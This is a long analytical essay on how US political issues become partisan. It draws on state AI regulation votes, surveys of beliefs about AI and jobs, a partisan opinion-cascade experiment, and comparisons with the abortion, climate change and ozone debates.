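| Bill | Who had to comply | Main requirement | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Courts and their suppliers | Publish how risk scores work | All in favour |
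| Illinois, 2019 | Employers | Tell applicants and get consent | Broadly in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers | Report applicants' race | A small bloc against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers | Test for discrimination and report | Against |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools | Stop buying facial recognition for now | Divided |

The Colorado bills are the most useful comparison because many of the same people voted on both, so changes in the legislature's membership can't explain the shift. A simple dislike of strong rules can't explain it either, since Republicans opposed the weaker law more solidly. Jacobson and colleagues give the academics much of the credit for agreement between the parties. In their survey, legislators of both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on average among seven groups to listen to about AI's ethical and social effects. But academics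 may be more willing to testify on an issue before it divides the parties, so their presence may be as much a sign of agreement as a cause of it.

The Colorado bills also differed in whom they regulated. The 2022 bill restricted police and schools, as Idaho's restricted courts, and Republicans can support such limits on government power out of ordinary conservative principle. The three bills that put duties on private companies did worse as their requirements went beyond notice and as businesses turned against them. On this reading, Idaho's unanimous vote is a poor precedent for rules on the companies that build advanced AI. Illinois's 2019 law is a closer precedent, though it required very little.

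Five bills are too few to separate these explanations. The insurance bill defined the problem in racial terms, set business against civil rights groups, and concerned an industry that the parties already disagreed about regulating. Any one of these features might have been enough to produce a party-line vote.

### Did sponsors' choices produce the agreement?

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early agreement on AI came from strategic choices by the people promoting the bills, not from the technology itself. AI had no settled political meaning, so promoters could pick a problem, a tool and a policy area that both parties would accept.

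Idaho is Jacobson and colleagues' best evidence. A bill that had barely survived its committee passed unanimously within weeks of a change in how the problem was defined, while the sponsor, the legislature and the technology stayed the same. But Chaney, the sponsor, seems to have compromised under pressure more than he planned a bipartisan strategy. He told MuckRock, in *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, that he would rather get rid of the tools than use biased ones. For Colorado, Jacobson and colleagues say that promoters combined schools with policing to avoid the partisan politics of criminal justice, but they quote no one giving that reason and mostly infer the strategy from how the vote turned out.

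The promoters were also lucky that AI threatened Idaho's bail companies and that Clearview was a weak lobbyist. Jacobson and colleagues expect both advantages to fade as threatened industries adapt or disappear and AI developers learn to lobby in every state. So even if sponsors' choices mattered a good deal before 2022, the same choices may achieve less in the better-funded state and federal fights that followed.

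Studying only enacted laws makes agreement look more common than it was. States considered over 150 AI bills in the period and enacted 19 that dealt specifically with AI, most of which set up study groups or encouraged the industry. Six imposed rules, and Jacobson and colleagues studied five of them, leaving out an Alabama law on facial recognition because they had too little material. In Idaho, where Republicans had a supermajority, a bill that Republicans disliked would have failed, so the study would not have included it. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the bills that failed because of partisan triggers. A fair test of the theory would include those bills, and would compare bills that defined the same problem differently in similar states.

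They also warn that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties accept a weak rule for incompatible reasons. Republicans may support a notice requirement because it costs little and implies that the state approves of the technology, while Democrats may support it as a first step towards stricter rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that notice alone would give employers an excuse to use discriminatory software. The survey supports the warning, since the parties were equally keen to start regulating but far apart on formal regulation. The Illinois votes support it less strongly, because only a few Republicans withdrew their support when the stricter bill came up.

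Mehlman and Perault, who have ties to the technology industry, read the early alliances differently. In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (May 2024), they argued that AI was creating a new division across party lines between optimists and sceptics about regulation. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, had failed to agree on competition bills but sponsored an AI bill together. In the House, a Republican and a Democrat both argued against creating a new AI agency.

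The legislator survey gives this view some support. Jacobson and colleagues looked for patterns in how 91 legislators answered 12 of the questions, including only those who had answered all 12. The main pattern set enthusiasm for innovation against concern for ethics and regulation. It accounted for 54% of the variation in answers and had little to do with party. But a division over how far to trust government rules may soon become partisan, because Republicans and Democrats already disagree about such rules on most other subjects.

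### What voters expect AI to do to workers

Voters can also connect AI to older disputes through their beliefs about who will gain and lose from it. A November 2023 survey by Borwein and colleagues linked beliefs about AI's economic effects to party preferences. Their paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, sorts people into four groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes the public contains a few hidden groups and works out which groups would best explain people's combinations of answers.

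Co-author Magistro (2026) names the groups in *Mapping the Mindsets*. "Complementers" think AI will make workers more capable, and "Substituters" think it will replace them. "Skeptics" doubt AI will have the effects people promise, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes the Skeptics as lacking decisive views, so they may differ little from the Uncertains. Borwein and colleagues say a "significant portion" of the public sees AI as a threat to consumers and workers.

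Complementers favour policies that help people adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they move to a lower-paid job. Substituters are more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

However, the Substituters' preferences span both parties, since new taxes and business regulation are usually Democratic causes and immigration limits are a Republican one. The research team's essay *The Coming AI Backlash* reports average support for several responses to job losses on a scale from 1 to 5. Regulating AI had broad support in both parties and came second overall, behind retraining, which averaged about 4. Immigration limits came first among Republicans, with an average of 4.0, but averaged 3.4 among all respondents.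 The essay also cites research by the political scientist Nicole Wu, who found that telling Americans about the threat from robots made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and turned Democrats against trade.

Fear of losing work to AI could therefore spread in both parties and still produce a partisan fight, with each party offering the remedy it already preferred. A poll limited to whether people were worried would show a small gap between the parties and would not measure their disagreement over remedies. Going by the 2023 survey, the parties would be most likely to agree on regulation, but respondents were rating only a general idea. Idaho's committee also agreed on a general idea until it had to decide how a court would test for bias.

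The link between beliefs and party may have changed since the survey, because Republicans were still the more worried party in 2023. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues also ran an experiment within the same survey, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, that compared reactions to AI and to moving jobs abroad. People generally preferred AI. According to PoliSciData, which summarises political science research, this preference was especially strong among American Democrats.

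A survey taken once also can't show whether people chose a party that matched their beliefs about AI or took those beliefs from their party. Magistro plans to ask 2,000 people the questions in each of four waves over 18 months. If beliefs shift first among people whose jobs are exposed to AI, regardless of party, experience would be the more likely cause. A shift among one party's supporters across all occupations would suggest that they were following their leaders.

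## Whether the first people to take sides decide the outcome

Voters can follow their party on AI only once the party has a position, and someone has to take that position first. If chance decides who goes first, it may also decide which party ends up on which side. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this by having several separate groups of Americans take positions on the same political questions.

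### Ten parallel groups

The design came from a 2006 experiment on pop music by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in a column for Bloomberg Opinion. People could download songs by unknown bands. A control group chose without seeing other people's choices, while members of eight other groups could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs never finished at the very bottom and the worst never reached the very top, but almost any other result was possible.

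Macy and colleagues recruited 2,271 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned them to ten groups of about 227. Each participant saw up to 20 statements in random order and said whether they agreed with each one. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find subjects on which people had few settled or partisan views, such as whether to tax companies where they have their headquarters or where they earn their revenue.

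At least one statement was about AI. Sunstein quotes it as "Artificial intelligence software should be used to detect online blackmailing on email systems." Another was about robot lawyers. Both were about uses of the technology, not about regulating the companies that build it or preventing a catastrophe.

In two of the ten groups, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that group had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if both had been equally likely to agree. Each answer updated the colour for the next person. Participants could see which party was more likely to agree, but not the size of the gap or the number of people who had answered. They were addressed as Democrats or Republicans but asked for their own opinion, and they didn't know that other groups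 existed.

### A cascade worked by hand

Suppose ten Democrats and ten Republicans are asked whether they agree that a government agency should test powerful AI models before release. In each party, two people will agree and two will disagree regardless of how others answer, and six have no view. Those six agree if they see that their own party is more likely to agree, and disagree if they see that the other party is.

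In the first run, the first two Democrats to answer happen to be the firm supporters. The first two Republicans are one supporter and one opponent. So far 100% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans have agreed, so the statement becomes associated with Democrats. The six undecided Democrats then agree and the six undecided Republicans disagree. After the last four people answer, eight Democrats and two Republicans support testing.

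The second run uses the same twenty people, but the two firm opponents are now the first Democrats to answer. The statement becomes a Republican position, and the undecided people give the opposite answers from the first run.

| Run | First two Democrats | First two Republicans | Colour | Democrats agreeing | Republicans agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both agree | One agrees | Blue | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
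| Second | Both disagree | One agrees | Red | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| No colours shown | Any | Any | None | 5 of 10 on average | 5 of 10 on average |

The parties end 60 points apart in both runs, but they swap sides from one run to the other. The runs differ only in the order of the queue, not in anyone's initial views.

Real participants followed their party much less closely. When they could see the colours, 62% of their answers matched the majority of earlier answers from their own party, compared with 51% when they couldn't. If 62% of one party and 38% of the other agreed with a statement, the gap would be 24 points, which is close to the actual gap.

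### How often the parties swapped sides

Without the colours, chance could explain the gap between the parties on all 20 statements in both groups. The gap averaged about 10 points among strong partisans and 8 points among everyone else. With the colours, it rose to 29 and 21 points. In one group, majorities of the two parties took opposite sides on six statements. Most Republicans supported the three on great books, obedience and gas engines, and most Democrats supported the three on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty.

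Macy and colleagues report that on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one group was more likely to disagree in another. For example, a majority of Democrats in one group supported a statement about student character that Republicans opposed, but the parties' positions were reversed in four other groups.

They also compared the eight groups in pairs, statement by statement. The parties had swapped places in 49% of these comparisons, about the same rate as a coin toss. A single statement can produce a swap in at most 16 of the 28 pairs, which happens when the groups split four against four, so the parties must have swapped places on at least 17 of the 20 statements. The count of 13 therefore probably leaves out reversals small enough to be noise.

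The size of the partisan gap on a statement differed by an average of 28 points from one group to another. Macy and colleagues report a difference of 0.6 points among the 463 people who saw no colours. That looks like a misprint, since two random halves of those people would differ by about seven points by chance alone, but 28 points is still much larger than seven.

The first ten people to answer were a good guide to everyone who came after them. The correlation between the partisan gap among those ten and the gap among later participants was 0.67. The gap in the groups without colours, which shows what people thought when left alone, was a worse guide. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Even the higher figure accounts for only 18% of the variation, compared with 45% for the first ten. (Most of the first ten could see the colours too, so they weren't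 ten independent opinions. By the tenth answer the cascade had already begun.)

Early accidents also determined which opinions went together. In two groups, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to disagree that life would be better in 100 years, and in a third they tended to agree. On average, the links between opinions in one group explained 3% of the variation in the links in another.

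### When people thought about the reasons

A second experiment with 2,310 people used the same statements and colours but turned the survey into a game. Before giving their own opinion, participants picked the best of three explanations for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree in a separate survey. They could win $100 for correct predictions.

Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people pay more attention to the colours, but it seems to have done the opposite. Participants went against the colour in 38% of their predictions, and their own opinions then tended to follow those predictions. The parties still divided and swapped sides, but less freely. The correlation with what people thought when left alone rose to 0.69, and the correlation with the first ten fell to 0.42.

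Macy and colleagues think asking for explanations drew attention to what each party might like about a statement, and away from what earlier participants had said. If so, first movers have the most influence over people who see a party label without considering why it's there. Most voters may respond to the details of AI policy this way, but the politicians, donors and campaigners who choose a party's position don't.

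### A likely split with an open direction

Suppose the first five Democrats and five Republicans to answer yes or no each decide by tossing a coin. About a quarter of the time, both parties will have the same number of yeses. Otherwise one party will have more, and it's equally likely to be either. If later participants follow their own party's early answers, a gap is likely from the start, but nobody can predict its direction. Similarly, a partisan split over AI could be unavoidable, as some people think, and early choices could still affect which party wants stricter rules.

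Advocates may not be able to use this. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, cites the experiment as a warning that polarization may be neither predictable nor controllable. Because early positions tend to stick, advocates have reason to care who sponsors the first bills, but they may not be able to tell in advance which sponsor will matter.

Opinion on AI is also no longer the blank slate that Macy and colleagues looked for. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If the first five people from each party were drawn at random from those populations, more Democrats than Republicans would hold that view 67% of the time, and more Republicans than Democrats 13% of the time. A cascade could still start with Republicans more supportive of regulation, but that is much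 less likely than the reverse.

*Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021) presents a mathematical model in which the final pattern of opinion depends more on who is connected to whom, and where the first people to take sides are in that network, than on what people were inclined to think. If the model is right, ten well-connected people would influence the outcome more than ten random ones.

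The other complication is that parties can divide over an issue on which they first agreed. *Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (2024) models people who copy their own party and avoid copying the other. Its example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Democrats and Republicans were equally cautious and wore masks. Parties that start out alike may both settle on the popular choice, or the larger party may settle on it while the smaller one moves to the opposite. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* develops the model and concludes that the parties always divide if dislike of the other side is stronger than attachment to one's own. More contact between the parties makes division easier, since it gives people more opponents to react against. If that is right, bipartisan support for AI rules in 2026 offers less protection against a later split than it seems to. But people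 in the model consider only who else has made each choice, so they reverse their choice much more easily than someone who fears losing a job would.

### What the experiment leaves out

Every statement in the eight groups was marked with a party's colour unless the parties were exactly tied. The experiment therefore shows what happens once people connect an issue with a party, but it can't show how often they make that connection. It probably makes splits look more common than they are, since most real issues are never labelled this way.

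The first movers were also anonymous members of the public. Macy and colleagues recognise that politicians usually play that role, and cite Zaller's example of President Nixon, who imposed wage and price controls in 1971 and caused a sharp reversal of opinion among ordinary Republicans. A president is a far stronger first mover than ten strangers, and his choice isn't random in the same way, because he has donors, advisers and an election to think about. With a president moving first, the direction of a split could be more predictable than in the experiment, or it could depend on one person's whim.

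Macy and colleagues deliberately excluded news reports, campaigns by social movements and advertising from their experiment. Participants couldn't talk to one another, which probably weakened the pressure to conform. They also had nothing at stake, whereas AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, according to an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website (*Entries Tagged "regulation"*). The essay adds that voters were divided after the elections over which party would control AI better, so the spending had not yet given either party a clear advantage on the issue.

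Finally, each participant answered each statement once, within minutes, and could not revisit it. The effects of early accidents might fade if people had longer. When the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music experiment, he found the groups drifting back towards the choices people made without influence. Macy and colleagues found no such drift between the first, middle and last thirds of their participants, though they don't rule it out over a longer period. Their design made drift less likely because the colour participants saw showed which party led, but not by how much. They defend this as realistic because it is easier to find out which party backs a policy than how many of its supporters do.

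### Decades instead of minutes

Real parties have changed sides much more slowly. In *Issue Evolution, Population Replacement, and Normal Partisan Change*, Carmines and Stimson (1981) proposed that certain issues change the parties gradually, a process they called issue evolution. They rejected the idea that a single "critical election" remakes the parties. Their main case was race. Republicans, as "the party of Lincoln", were typically more liberal on racial questions than Democrats before the 1950s and 1960s, and the two parties exchanged positions over two or three decades.

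In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) describe a sequence that begins when politicians in Congress change their behaviour. The public then notices that the parties differ, people's feelings about the parties change, and finally some people change party. As in Macy's groups, a small number of people move first and many others react. But the first movers in Congress are professionals whom voters can remove, and each stage takes years.

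Adams found the same sequence on abortion, where the parties in Congress began moving apart most of a decade before their voters did. House Republicans hardly moved, casting around 20% of their votes on the pro-choice side throughout. The change came from Republican senators and from Democrats in both chambers. An observer in 1975 might have guessed where the Republican Party was heading from its House members' votes, but would have learned little from the Senate.

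In Macy's experiment, each participant's party was fixed from the first question, so only opinions could change. Voters could also change parties. A pro-choice Republican who kept hearing pro-life messages from the party could adopt its view or leave. *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice* (Erikson, 2024) followed the same people from 1982 to 1997. Among voters who thought about politics in ideological terms, especially women, people changed party to match their views on abortion more often than they changed their views to match their party. Some of the partisan gap on abortion therefore came from people who switched parties and kept their opinions.

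Activists' part in this is the subject of *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) by the political scientist David Karol. Karol treats a party as a coalition of groups that each care intensely about a few issues, with politicians as its managers. How fast a party moves depends on where the pressure comes from:

- A group already inside the party can change its mind. Labour unions turned against free trade as imports grew in the late 1960s and 1970s, and Democratic politicians, many of them long in office, followed quickly.
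- A party can take in a new group. Republicans did this with religious conservatives on abortion and with gun owners on gun control, and it took longer because much of the change had to wait for new politicians.
- On issues without an organised group behind them, such as the overall level of defence spending, politicians have more freedom to experiment, and the positions they adopt are less stable.

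Karol also argues that sitting politicians change position more often than earlier scholars recognised. Adams found that hardly any had done so on abortion, and treated George H. W. Bush's move from moderate to firmly pro-life as notorious because it was so unusual. Changing sides on AI should be easier, since most members of Congress have said little about it that an opponent could quote against them.

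On Karol's account, a union or a church that already belongs to a party's coalition could probably change that party's position on AI faster than safety advocates could from outside. The anti-abortion movement had to fight in Republican primaries for years to get a similar result, and it had large numbers of committed voters. Safety advocates have far fewer.

### Whether existing supporters fix the direction

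The abortion case looks less like an accident if voters sorted themselves before politicians did. O'Brian found that by 1972, people who opposed abortion were more likely to vote Republican for president, seven years before the parties in Congress diverged. Ordinary white evangelicals also held conservative views on abortion before their leaders joined the pro-life movement. In this account, activists could tie opposition to abortion to other conservative causes because so many of the people who opposed abortion already supported those causes.

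Macy and colleagues don't dispute that deep religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects like abortion. They limit their claim to newly emerging issues, where people's own leanings are weak compared with the influence of other partisans. The two accounts differ mainly on how many issues fit that description. Since the 1970s, new disputes have tended to line up with existing party divisions, which leaves less for first movers to decide.

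O'Brian's explanation still leaves some room for earlier choices, because both sides' alliances on abortion followed from the Republicans' recruitment of racial conservatives. If the parties had made different appeals on civil rights in the 1960s, the same opinions about abortion might have led them in other directions. But by the time anti-abortion campaigners were choosing allies, they could not change those appeals.

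Existing loyalties best predict where the parties will stand on whether government should regulate AI companies. Democrats are generally more willing to regulate business, and they already want more regulation of AI. It would take a very strong push to make them the party that favors leaving AI companies alone. Loyalties are less useful for predicting which party will worry more about the technology itself, since Republicans were more concerned than Democrats as recently as 2023.

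Voters' other opinions also steer them less toward one side on AI than they did on abortion in 1970, since people who expect AI to replace workers tend to want remedies from both parties.

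## How climate change split the parties and the ozone layer did not

Voters had little partisan reason to take a side on global warming when it reached national politics in the summer of 1988. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found virtually no difference in 1990 between how much Democrats, independents and Republicans worried about it. By 2010, global warming divided partisans more than any other national problem Gallup asked about. Damage to the ozone layer was also on the national agenda in the late 1980s, but it never produced a lasting party fight, even though it too began with scientists warning about invisible gases and led to a treaty that restricted American industry.

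### From no gap to more than 50 points

Politicians divided before voters did. Democrats in Congress had tended to be greener than Republicans since at least the early 1970s, but big environmental laws still passed easily. In 1990, the House passed a major expansion of the Clean Air Act by 401 votes to 25 (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). Its cosponsors included James Inhofe, who later became a leading climate sceptic in the Senate. By 2013, the parties' average scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress on their environmental votes, were more than 70 points apart.

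An early sign of division among voters came in the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed Americans immediately before and after the campaign. National opinion barely moved overall, but *American Opinion on Global Warming* (1998), by the same researchers, reported that it had become more politicised. In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun, so the effect either didn't reach every question or didn't last.

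The gap on that question opened in the next decade. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) draws on ten Gallup surveys, one each March from 2001 to 2010. The table shows some of those years, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Share saying warming has already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
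| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

Each survey included roughly 400 people from each party, so the margin of error on a gap is at least six points. Small changes from year to year therefore mean nothing, but the larger ones are clear enough. Up to 2008, the gap grew mainly because belief among Democrats rose by 15 points, while belief among Republicans fell by seven. Republican belief then fell another 13 points in two years.

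The gap has kept growing since, mostly because Democrats' views have shifted. In Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which covers March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said warming had begun. The comparison with 2010 is rough because Gallup may have sorted independents differently from McCright and Dunlap. Gallup's gap on whether human activity is the main cause grew from 20 points in 2001 to 62 in 2026. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that Pew found a smaller gap on the cause, 54 points. The difference is partly because Pew let people say they weren't sure. Pew also found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

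### Organised doubt

McCright and Dunlap trace the division to a campaign against climate science. In the early 1990s, conservative foundations and think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, began promoting a handful of scientists who disputed the evidence. Journalists, used to quoting both sides of an argument, gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field justified. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders there promoted the same scientists. Krosnick and Visser mention in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (1998) that business groups also bought advertising during the Kyoto debate.

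The timing of the fossil fuel industry's attacks on climate science fits the split among politicians better than the split among voters. Many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped the attacks after 1997, and the gap between Republican and Democratic voters grew most after that. But think tanks continued without them, and officials in George W. Bush's administration challenged the science from inside the government.

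McCright and Dunlap's statistics show that party predicted people's beliefs about warming more strongly as the decade went on, even after allowing for age, income, education and religious attendance. They can't establish who was responsible, because a different set of causes could have produced the same survey results. The account of think tanks and oil companies comes from earlier research. Among Democrats, 79% of graduates and 59% of everyone else said warming had begun, while among Republicans the figures were 45% and 40%. Zaller's model would predict this pattern if educated people hear more from their own side, so it does point to political messages of some kind, but it doesn't show which side's messages had the effect.

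The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that organised denial reached many voters. *Unbalanced*, their essay for the Breakthrough Institute think tank, summarises their study of news coverage from 1984 to 2014. People and groups who denied climate science appeared in at most a quarter of articles, and most kinds of denier became rarer over time. Industry groups came to appear more often, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, and most of those came around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014.

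A quarter of articles is still a lot of exposure for a fringe scientific view. *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (Climate Social Science Network, 2020) describes a study in which the sociologist Rachel Wetts used plagiarism-detection software to see which of 1,768 press releases newspapers had drawn on. Wetts also found that journalists favoured opponents of climate action. The two results are compatible, because each opposing release could be more likely to get coverage even if opponents appeared in a minority of stories. Wetts's count also included opposition to climate policy, which needn't involve denying the science. Neither study covers what people heard from friends and neighbours, and Magnus, an econometrician, found that social pressure shaped American climate opinion much more than the media did.

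Merkley and Stecula accept that the denial campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders, so industry may have played a larger role than their news counts suggest. A company trying to stop a climate law needs to persuade 41 senators. If those senators then repeat the argument to their voters, the public can become sceptical without hearing of the think tank that supplied it.

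### Al Gore and messages from Democrats

Merkley and Stecula think Republican voters were reacting mainly against Democrats. Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the 2000 Democratic presidential candidate, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in May 2006. Merkley and Stecula report in The Conversation article *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth* that Gore featured in 48% of Fox News's climate stories that year and 57% the next. Inhofe featured in none in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Three-quarters of Republicans viewed Gore unfavourably when the film came out.

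Gore was part of a wider imbalance in climate coverage. By the late 2000s, Democratic politicians sometimes appeared in more than half of climate stories, and 90% to 100% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans' presence declined after 2001, eventually to under 10% of stories, and they often took no clear position. While Bush was president, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. In Obama's second term, over 40% opposed either the science or policies to cut emissions.

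In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether Democratic messages came before Republican scepticism about climate change. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014, and a yearly one going back to 1986, and used software to count party messages in the news over the same periods. If Republicans were reacting to Democrats, scepticism should have risen after Democrats appeared in more climate stories. If Democrats were responding to scepticism, the order should have been reversed. Democratic messages tended to come first.

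The order of events is weak evidence of causation, especially with only 56 quarters of data. When Congress takes up a climate bill, Democrats talk about climate change more, industry lobbies harder and conservatives start to hear what the bill would cost. Any of these could make Republicans more sceptical a few months later.

An experiment by Merkley and Stecula with 3,000 Americans avoids that problem. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers than those who didn't, which shows that a Democratic endorsement can put Republicans off. But the parties had already split by the time of the experiment, so Republicans in 2001 might not have reacted the same way. Another limitation is that the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

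Gallup's yearly figures don't fit well with the idea that Gore's film caused most of the split between the parties. The gap had grown from 11 points to 25 by March 2006, two months before the film's release. That was almost half of the decade's increase. A year later, when Gore was getting heavy news coverage, the gap was 24 points and Republicans were no more sceptical than before. It rose to 33 points in 2008, but more than half of that rise came from Democrats becoming more convinced. The steep fall in Republican belief came after March 2008, in a period that included a deep recession, Obama's election and a climate bill in Congress.

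The Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) uses different poll questions to argue that the film did add to polarization. Between 2006 and 2008, Gallup's partisan gap on worrying at least a fair amount about warming rose from 24 points to 35, and its gap on human causes rose from 36 to 41. Pew's gaps on two similar questions each rose by five. A five-point rise between two polls of this size could easily be chance, but all four gaps rose, which is suggestive. The article also quotes Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale, who said the film engaged some people but turned off at least as many, because they already disliked Gore. Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright (of the Gallup study) replied that no reputable researcher would claim Gore contributed to partisanship on climate. That goes too far, given the experiment. Corner's *Al Gore’s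 Inconvenient Sequel could just make climate rift worse* (2017) fits the evidence better, calling Gore a lightning rod for the division without saying he caused it.

Gore seems to be only part of the explanation. In Guber's figures, worry about global warming rose and fell together with worry about air and water pollution, and by 2010 the parties had moved apart on those too, and even on rainforests. On a scale of environmental worry from 0 to 18, a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, other things being equal, and four and a half points higher in 2010. Guber suggests that Gore helped to politicise global warming, but a backlash against a film about carbon dioxide doesn't obviously explain why Republicans worried less about toxic waste.

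Political leaders as a group are a better-supported explanation. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Tesler checked the result over time, across countries and by experiment. Conservatives had religious reasons to doubt evolution whatever politicians said, but seem to have learned to doubt climate change from public debate.

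### The price of the remedies

Leaders need a reason to disagree, and cutting emissions gave conservatives several. McCright and Dunlap point out that a binding climate treaty threatened things American conservatives cared about, including economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty. Guber recounts that the environmental sociologist Riley Dunlap and a colleague warned as early as 1974 that agreement on the environment wouldn't survive once people saw what protecting it would cost business and how much the government would have to intervene.

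Objections to a remedy can also change what people believe about the problem. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which the Breakthrough Institute article describes, some people read about restrictions on carbon emissions before judging the evidence for climate change. Others read about nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool it), and a control group read something unrelated. Compared with the control group, people who read about restrictions were more divided, and those who read about nuclear power or geoengineering were less divided. UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change Based on Politics* mentions other experiments in which people rejected evidence of a problem because they disliked its possible solutions.

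Because the researchers chose who read what, these experiments show that remedies can cause division, but not how much of the real gap arose this way. Cost also explains the timing poorly. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, so Democrats worried about the cost too. The following year, voters of the two parties still gave the same answer when asked whether warming had begun. Guber cites research that found the Republican Party an anomaly compared with conservative parties abroad, most of which had the same reasons to dislike regulation. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) connects the climate split to the parties' wider polarization, which would help explain why American conservatives reacted as they did and why the split came when it did.

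### What happened with ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying this ozone. The companies that made CFCs disputed this for years, and the debate at that stage looked much like the later one over climate change.

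DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986. It could develop substitutes more easily than most of its competitors, and a treaty that restricted cheap CFCs would create a market for more expensive replacements. President Reagan's administration was divided. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, but Reagan backed a treaty. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve its use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

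In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein argued that the United States backed the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol largely because of what each would cost the country and what the country would get in return. These are the estimates he used, in billions of dollars.

| Treaty | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
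| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal, if the United States had acted alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto | 12 | 325 | 4 cents |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and depend on how much weight they gave to distant harms. Those figures also cover only one modest treaty that exempted fast-growing countries, and a better-designed one could have done more good per dollar. Sunstein used the comparison to explain what governments did, and it doesn't test why voters divided over climate change but not the ozone layer.

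The evidence of ozone loss was also clearer. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, and satellite images soon showed a "hole" that anyone could understand. Negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were to blame, so the hole probably mattered more as an alarm than as proof. No evidence of warming was as simple, and people could cite the weather for or against it. In February 2010, organisers of the Winter Olympics in Vancouver had to bring in snow while heavy snow covered Washington, where Inhofe's family built an igloo near the Capitol and named it "Al Gore's New Home."

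In 1995, the House Republicans Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to repeal or delay the American ban on CFCs, but the bills did not pass. By then, manufacturers had invested in substitutes and did not want to compete with CFCs. Some Republicans were sceptical about ozone depletion, as some were about climate change, but few businesses stood to gain from their scepticism.

### Gore, costs and interests

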